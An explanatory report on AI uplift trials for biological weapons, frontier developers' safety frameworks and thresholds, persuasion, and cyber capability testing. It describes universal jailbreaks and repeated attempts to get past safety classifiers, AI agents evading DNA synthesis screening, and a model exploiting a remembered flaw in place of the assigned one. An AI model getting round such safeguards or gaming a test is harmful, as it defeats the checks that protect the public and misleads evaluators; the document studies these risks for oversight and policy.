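Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The constant, 7.85, is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values. It sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent and the chance of detecting a real effect (the power) at 80 per cent. If a model doubles success from 6 to 12 per cent, the top of the fraction is 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162, the bottom is 0.06² = 0.0036, and n is 353. A slightly more exact formula gives 356 people per group, or 712 in all. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, would need about 281 per group.

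Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test and planned for 75 people per group, which was reasonable because pilot work had suggested completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. But the completion rate in the control group was only 6.6 per cent. They calculate that, at this rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12 per cent) and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17 per cent). Choosing an easier outcome helps, but confirming a rise of the size seen in cell culture, from 55 to 69 per cent, would still take about 200 people per group under a two-sided test.

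The Los Alamos pilot had five people per group. Three of those using OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of those who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still arise about one time in four. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and record in detail how people use the models. Close observation did reveal things that a success rate would hide, such as an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But observation cannot measure how large an effect is, and decisions about releasing a model depend on the size.

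Money may be less of an obstacle to running these trials than staff. In lessons published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the Cambridge trial's authors puts its cost at 1.9 million dollars, within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost to build. The trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

### Written protocols and computer-based tasks

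Results on written tasks look quite different. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery (recreating a virus from its genetic material) compared with novices who had only the internet. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described them as "almost five times more likely" to succeed, but a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities only when success is rare. If 10 per cent of the control group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34 per cent with a model, or 3.4 times the success rate. If 30 per cent had succeeded, it would mean 67 per cent, or 2.2 times the success rate, which is still a large effect.

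*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets, including virology troubleshooting questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert score for comparison, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The design was also looser than in Cambridge, as ten participants alternated between working with and without models, and a few found some of the questions online.

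AI developers have run their own planning trials, in which people draft an attack plan and experts grade it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one by Anthropic and none by six other companies. Anthropic's contractors recruited groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues list the Claude Opus 4 group's score as 2.53 times the control group's. In groups this small, one skilled planner can change the average a lot.

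Amazon's trial was larger and covered all four types of weapon. Some participants planned with a search engine, some with a model, and some made a plan without the model, then used the model to revise it on a second day. Expert graders, who did not know which plans had AI help, sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert's. But the team confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons. Evidently, a model can give excellent instructions without adding much to what a novice could find. The figures for improving an existing plan need more caution, because the control group did not return for a second day, and another day's work would improve many plans even without a model.

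Reflection, another developer, tested a more recent model in a much smaller trial. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The company found no statistically significant difference between the two and concluded that neither gives novices material help. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the trial had no group that used only the internet, and without one, two equally helpful models would look the same as two useless ones.

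### Why plans improve more than experiments

Writing a protocol tests knowledge and reasoning, but bench work also requires tacit skill and troubleshooting. Participants in both Cambridge groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Scoring further widens the gap between results on written plans and success in the lab. A plan with one serious error can still score nine out of ten, even though the experiment would usually yield nothing. A model that raises the average plan's score from five to eight may therefore produce hardly any more successful experiments. Completion rates could climb quickly once its advice is good enough to keep whole procedures free of fatal mistakes.

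Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations from the Cambridge trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill was not the only problem. In cloning, the one task where the group with models did slightly worse, mid-2025 models recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method. The 2026 models in the reanalysis did better. This matters for the forecast because developers are actively fixing bad advice, whereas better models would change little if a lack of manual skill had caused the failures.

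Models also seem to be getting better at troubleshooting. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that within a year its models went from scoring below world-class experts on a test of virology troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers tend to leave out. Both test the kind of help that the Cambridge participants often failed to get, but neither measures uplift, because neither involves a novice at a bench.

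### Old models, inexperienced users and missing experts

Four new frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running. Participants were given two of the newer models late in the trial, including GPT-5, but they did most of their work with models that were out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. METR suggests running large trials about every six months to check whether quicker benchmarks still predict real performance. This would suit a company that hosts its own model, since it can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but it is little use for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall. Laboratory results for 2026 models have been slow to arrive, and in November Reflection described its own laboratory trials as in their early stages.

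Participants also used the models badly. All Cambridge participants had four hours of training, but 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failing culture might be the most useful thing they could send. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Uplift could therefore grow without new models, as people get better at working with AI. Cambridge participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, which is some evidence against this. But people who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

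Trials with novices provide little evidence about experts, who may be the more worrying group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Early results from planning tasks weakly support this. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, 50 biology experts gained more from GPT-4 than 50 students did, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a significant gain among PhD-level biologists, who scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 without, although no plan was judged fully workable. Both studies tested planning on paper, not laboratory work. A laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are scarce and somebody has to define success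 for research that nobody has done before.

### The sceptical case

In December 2024, Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that existing studies did not show an immediate danger. They found that much of the literature was speculative, and that access to information is only one of the steps that lead to a biological attack. A model that makes one step easier adds little risk if the others remain difficult. The best trial evidence then available supported their conclusion. The research organisation RAND had compared 15 teams planning attacks with and without models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

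Later results have weakened the sceptics' case about information. Novices with 2025 models wrote much better protocols and answered much harder questions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. The sceptics' case about laboratory work has held up better. After learning the Cambridge results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, according to Parry and colleagues. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7 per cent when asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25 per cent of participants succeed with models and 5 per cent without.

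But a whole-chain argument depends on the remaining barriers holding, and inexperience may be a weak one. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The control group in Cambridge gives this some support, since five people with almost no laboratory experience, no teacher and no AI completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks. Making a dangerous virus would be harder, and these five had a working laboratory and all their materials. Still, if one novice in fifteen can get past a barrier without help, it offers poor protection when many people try.

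### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Cambridge participants received the DNA they needed, but most people planning to build a virus would have to buy it. A company that makes DNA to order can use *synthesis screening*, which compares each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If a sequence matches, the company verifies that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The check works the same way whether the buyer is a novice or an expert, and whether their advice came from a commercial model with safeguards or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Screening does little to hinder ordinary researchers, unlike a model that refuses to discuss virology.

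If DNA is hard to buy, the overall chance of success stays low even if a model helps with every other step, as with the scarce material in the earlier pathway example. This protection depends on nearly every supplier screening orders, since a determined buyer needs only one that doesn't. It also depends on screening improving as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on tests of designing DNA fragments and of evading synthesis screening.

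Governments have been slow to require suppliers to screen orders. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework said that scientists with federal research funding would have to buy from suppliers who screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for an enforceable requirement on federally funded institutions. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. At the end of 2025, neither American federal law nor British law required suppliers to screen private customers' orders.

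## How company safety frameworks set thresholds for facts and for expertise

The leading AI developers use *safety frameworks* to decide when a result like the Cambridge trial's should change how they treat a model. In these published documents, a company names the harms it considers most serious, describes how capable a model would have to be to make each one more likely, and says what it will do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI published its first the same year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three have since revised theirs. The companies have had particular trouble with models that might replace an expert, because tests and safeguards designed for beginners don't carry over well.

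### From a threat model to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains the first step most clearly. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need. Those capabilities become a threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level.

Testers then have to find out how close a model is to a threshold. Since models improve between tests, Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores. If the results leave doubt, an internal committee can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The committee then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders,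 who decide. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model that crosses a threshold needs two kinds of protection. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks make it harder for users to misuse the model on the company's service. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's parameters, which matters because a thief could run the copy without any of those protections.

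Other companies follow a similar pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Eight of the developers described conditions for halting development, and seven covered elicitation.

### Three sets of thresholds for biology and chemistry

The current frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but the levels measure different things.

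| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Main response at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Replaces scarce world-class specialists on a well-funded team developing a novel weapon | Extends existing protections to more uses; advises policymakers on detection and response |
| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Help to the same actors, with additional expected harm on a severe scale | Requires a safety case before outside release; recommends stronger security |
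| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole process without people | Halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

Google DeepMind added its lower threshold in version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026, as one of its new "tracked capability levels". These levels cover risks that are significant but not severe, and they call for a lighter version of the same process, without a full safety case. The lower and higher thresholds concern the same actors and differ only in the size of the harm, so they don't separate a lone biology graduate from a small team of PhDs, although a model might help one far more than the other.

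All three companies measure a model's help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best models of 2023. These baselines don't rise with each release, but the companies can still consider other available models when they decide what to do about a dangerous one. Google DeepMind may judge a release acceptable partly because other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on this kind of comparison needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a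 separate body that oversees the company.

OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025. That version calls the higher thresholds "Critical" and says that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching those levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 framework to class the model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes a framework for safe training as work in progress. OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early December.

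### Helping a graduate and replacing a specialist

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) distinguishes most clearly between help for beginners and help for experts. Its threshold for *non-novel* weapons covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, but it can already exist.

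The threshold for *novel* weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Such a team can do most of the work but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist well enough for the team to develop and deploy a new weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than COVID-19's.

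In the earlier pathway arithmetic, the beginner resembles the general-help case, with a low chance of success at every step. The team is closer to the missing-fact case, since it is competent at most steps and stuck at one. If the model raises the chance of success at that step from 0.05 to 0.4, the team's overall chance becomes eight times as high. But the team lacks a specialist's judgement, which isn't written in any document that a developer could filter out, so the risk depends on the model's capability even though the pathway resembles a knowledge-dependent one.

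The novel-weapons threshold also needs different evidence. Researchers can use question sets and randomised trials to study how much a model helps beginners, because beginners are plentiful and harmless stand-in tasks exist. Nobody is likely to run the equivalent trial for novel weapons, which would compare whole teams. If the model raised a team's chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent, the formula for trial sizes gives about 73 teams per group, and each team would need a budget in the millions. The researchers would also need a safe stand-in for inventing a weapon.

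Anthropic relies mainly on experts who work with the model and judge how much it contributes. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case for placing that model below the novel-weapons threshold came from such exercises, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These are the right qualities to look for in a substitute for a specialist, but the method takes a lot of skilled labour for each new model, and the result depends on which experts take part. To MCNAIR's knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May 2026, with an earlier model.

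Safeguards against beginners mainly have to stop easy workarounds from spreading. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that its threat model for beginners involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets around the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft of the model. Anthropic therefore screens conversations with classifiers, rewards outsiders who report jailbreaks, searches for jailbreaks already in circulation, and makes exemptions for researchers it trusts.

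A well-funded team can keep trying to get past a classifier. Suppose the classifier stops 99 attempts in 100 and each attempt is independent. Someone who gives up after ten tries has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once, while a team that makes 500 tries has more than a 99% chance. A company would have to notice the repeated attempts and close the accounts. The team might also try to steal the model. Anthropic says that protection at this level would probably require both safeguards that even well-resourced groups could not reliably defeat and security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels on a RAND scale.

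Those are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying pathways, and advise policymakers on detection and response. It expects to meet its industry-wide standard for the non-novel threshold continuously, though it offers no guarantee, and it doesn't state the same expectation for novel weapons.

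Wider restrictions also place a greater burden on honest users. A beginner's request for help with a known weapon often stands out, but a specialist's question may look the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that could also serve weapons. Giving access to vetted users is the obvious way to reduce the burden, but vetting is less reliable for specialists than for beginners, because a capable state programme may have real scientists and a respectable laboratory.

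### What the 2026 Risk Reports concluded

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published its reasoning in *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months. Each report covers the company's publicly available models and some of its internal ones. The company has to describe the threat models, the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. System cards accompany individual models and mostly report test results, whereas a Risk Report is meant to be closer to a safety case for the whole company.

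The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, focused on Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the risk from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible". The model had shown high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry in tests, so this rating depended heavily on safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced actors develop novel weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them. It still rated the risk from novel weapons slightly higher, as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

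Anthropic was more worried about the novel-weapons threat, even though it had concluded that its model lacked that capability. One reason is that this conclusion rested on a judgement about the limits of the model's expertise, whereas outsiders can test a classifier by attacking it. Anthropic listed only continued monitoring of capabilities as protection against the threat. The possible damage was also larger, and the company called the threat model inherently uncertain.

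Anthropic had redefined the novel-weapons threshold by its next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026). February's threat model concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new definition includes damage comparable to it, so the two reports assess slightly different risks from novel weapons. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic said in August that it was acting as though its models had crossed the non-novel threshold. It did not say that they could replace the scarce experts described in the novel-weapons threshold.

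OpenAI has likewise treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This caution is sensible, but it makes a model's formal status a poor guide to how much help the model gives. Anthropic was already applying its stronger protections before August, so the new wording changed less than it might seem to.

The August report also disclosed a serious gap in those protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biology classifiers did not screen traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker.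 February's "very low" rating falls within those eleven months. Tests of how well a classifier resists jailbreaks would not have revealed that it wasn't screening a whole group of users. The gap is not evidence that anyone used it to pursue a weapon.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of actor in the novel-weapons threshold already uses AI. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed a separate Anthropic report on misuse in September 2026, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the findings included "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. This is evidence about the number of attempts, but not about how much the models helped.

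### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic organised its framework around AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. A model that reached a threshold needed the next level of protection, and the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 then replaced this scheme for future models. Anthropic still uses the labels for its present protections, but for more capable models it now sets out the argument a developer should be able to make and which actors that argument should cover.

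The change had begun by October 2024, when Anthropic dropped details specified in the 2023 version, such as how much computing power to spend on elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

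Later models strengthened that argument. Once a model gets nearly every question right, the next model can be much more capable and score about the same. In August 2026, Anthropic reported less confidence in its assessment of an unreleased system, Model 2, than in earlier assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A rule based on such a test's score would stop working when it was most needed. In a written argument, the company can combine test results with expert judgement, records of actual use and the strength of its safeguards.

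Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to measurement, arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

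These two reasons support different changes. Saturated tests are a good reason to replace a checklist with an argument, but not to make the resulting obligation depend on what competitors do. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise not to release a model without a convincing safety argument, but it dropped that promise because of competition. Readers who doubt that a unilateral pause would backfire can accept everything Anthropic says about tests and still consider the new policy weaker.

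At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally decide whether a report's reasoning is adequate. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted report. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic does not have to accept them.

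METR (2026) was an early test of outside review. Using some material that Anthropic had not made public, METR examined the part of the February report that put the risk from automated research at "very low" and concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The criticism does not by itself mean that the risk was high, and it doesn't cover the chapters on weapons. It does show that outsiders can find fault with an argument, which would be hard to do with a list of completed controls, but the company still decides whether to change course.

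Critics have found similar weaknesses in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked capability levels but calls the new section on governance thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, which leaves few commitments it can be held to. A precise capability threshold does not solve that problem, since OpenAI could agree that a model is dangerous and still accept weak evidence that its protections are sufficient.

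Anthropic has kept fairly concrete commitments for known weapons and untrained users, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. A fixed minimum works there because the company knows roughly which requests to block and can test whether it blocks them. Listing the requests to block is much harder for a model that replaces a world-class specialist, and an argument that outsiders can challenge may be the best available substitute for a fixed minimum.

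### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion is an even more general skill. A model that can talk a smoker into quitting may also be able to talk a voter into staying at home, and a list of dangerous facts can't distinguish the two uses. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the highest persuasion threshold described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests.

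OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It now gives full tracking only to risks that meet five criteria:

1. there is a plausible causal pathway from the capability to severe harm;
2. tests can measure capabilities that closely track that harm;
3. the harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage;
4. the outcome was not achievable in the same way, or on the same scale or budget, with the tools of 2021;
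5. the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would do instead, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Persuasion also fits the fifth criterion poorly, since campaigns usually take time and opponents can answer them.

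In the same revision, OpenAI stopped fully tracking nuclear and radiological weapons but kept them as a research subject. It explained that much of the necessary information is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are major physical barriers, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Mowshowitz thought persuasion deserved at least the same research status. In his view, some aspects of persuasion do need a response from society, but the developer should still watch for an extreme version of the skill.

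Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, though it still describes the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind and OpenAI partly agree about the threat, so much of their disagreement is about what a safety framework is for. Google DeepMind expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and considers social defences viable. It uses those points to argue against very costly security for the model's parameters, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion counts against tracking slow and reversible harms at all.

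A randomised trial can compare how far model-written and human-written messages move people's opinions, but a shift of a few points on a questionnaire does not show that the model could cause mass casualties or economic collapse. That also depends on how many people a campaign reaches, whether they trust the source, and whether the effect lasts until they act. Google DeepMind's definition at least covers behaviour as well as belief, and refers to particular high-stakes settings.

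In May 2026, OpenAI put manipulation back into a formal document, though not into the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition of harm is broader than the Preparedness Framework's and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI set three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, since a coordinated campaign may show up only across many accounts, and each message could look like ordinary political writing. But a developer can do this monitoring only on models it hosts itself.

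## Models that find and exploit software flaws

Hacking, like persuasion, is a general skill, but testers can measure it much better because an attack on a computer usually either works or fails. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner never intended, and an *exploit* is a program that takes advantage of one. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

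Suppose a hospital's booking program has a flaw that exposes patients' records. The hospital's engineer and a thief would both look for it by reading the code, guessing where the programmer made a mistake, trying unusual inputs, and revising the guess when nothing happened. Their work would differ only after they found the flaw, and perhaps not even then, because an engineer may write a working exploit to prove that a repair is urgent. Deleting a model's knowledge of every known vulnerability would do little to stop the thief, who would most like a flaw that nobody has listed. Hacking therefore depends more clearly on general capabilities than biological misuse does, where materials, manual skill and specific facts all matter.

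CSIS gives two reasons why AI has advanced faster in this field than in other dangerous ones. The whole operation takes place on computers, so a model needs no laboratory, and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Defenders benefit from the same progress. In a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software but produced only 11 patches. Because repairs lag behind discoveries and a patch protects users only once they install it, some developers give their most capable models to selected defenders first.

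### Exam questions, puzzles and simulated networks

The least realistic tests are exam questions, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which measure only knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved to puzzles and later to simulated networks as each kind of test became too easy.

In *capture-the-flag* challenges, a tester hides a short piece of text in a deliberately flawed system and the model has to break in and find it. Scoring is automatic, and the tester can set the difficulty. But a challenge usually tests only one skill, and it always has a solution. AISI grades its challenges at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, this Anthropic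 model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time.

Real attacks combine many such skills, so AISI built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

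Small differences in a model's reliability matter a lot over a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3 per cent of them to complete the chain in three attempts out of ten. Raising that to 98.4 per cent would double the completion rate to six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement can look like a large jump in ability.

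Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial ones. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish how much better the newer version was at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead almost one time in five. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. AISI expects that both versions would have done better with a larger computing budget.

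Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it hardly lessens the concern, because two companies had reached roughly the same ability by May.

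### How fast the time horizon is growing

AISI also measures the time horizon on its shorter cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80 per cent. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the revised rate.

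Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 was solving five of the six every time. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite, would have taken about 26 months. AISI doesn't know whether the two models began a faster trend or were a single jump.

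The test is now too easy to measure the full ability of the best models. AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, partly to keep results comparable over time. Without that cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. So the published figures understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do. The figures are also uncertain because experts timed themselves on little more than a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. But the trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out.

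Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons on general software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The security research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement makes the general pace more credible, but the three estimates use much the same method and would share its faults. None of them measures performance against a defended network.

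### Tests on real software

When OpenAI evaluated its model Astra in the summer of 2026, it retired its own capture-the-flag puzzles and a benchmark of published vulnerabilities because recent models had scored close to the maximum on both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replacements, most of which use real software. One, ExploitBench, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and the official fix, and must produce a working exploit. Testers give partial credit for progress. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at its lowest setting for reasoning effort.

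OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score, which was meant to measure skill. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also discovered two zero-days, which it could not have remembered from any public source. The new version will have the same problem once later models train on text about those 20 flaws.

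The most realistic tests use current products with no planted flaws. The security company Irregular gives a model a goal, such as gaining control of a particular program, and leaves it to work out how. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
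| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
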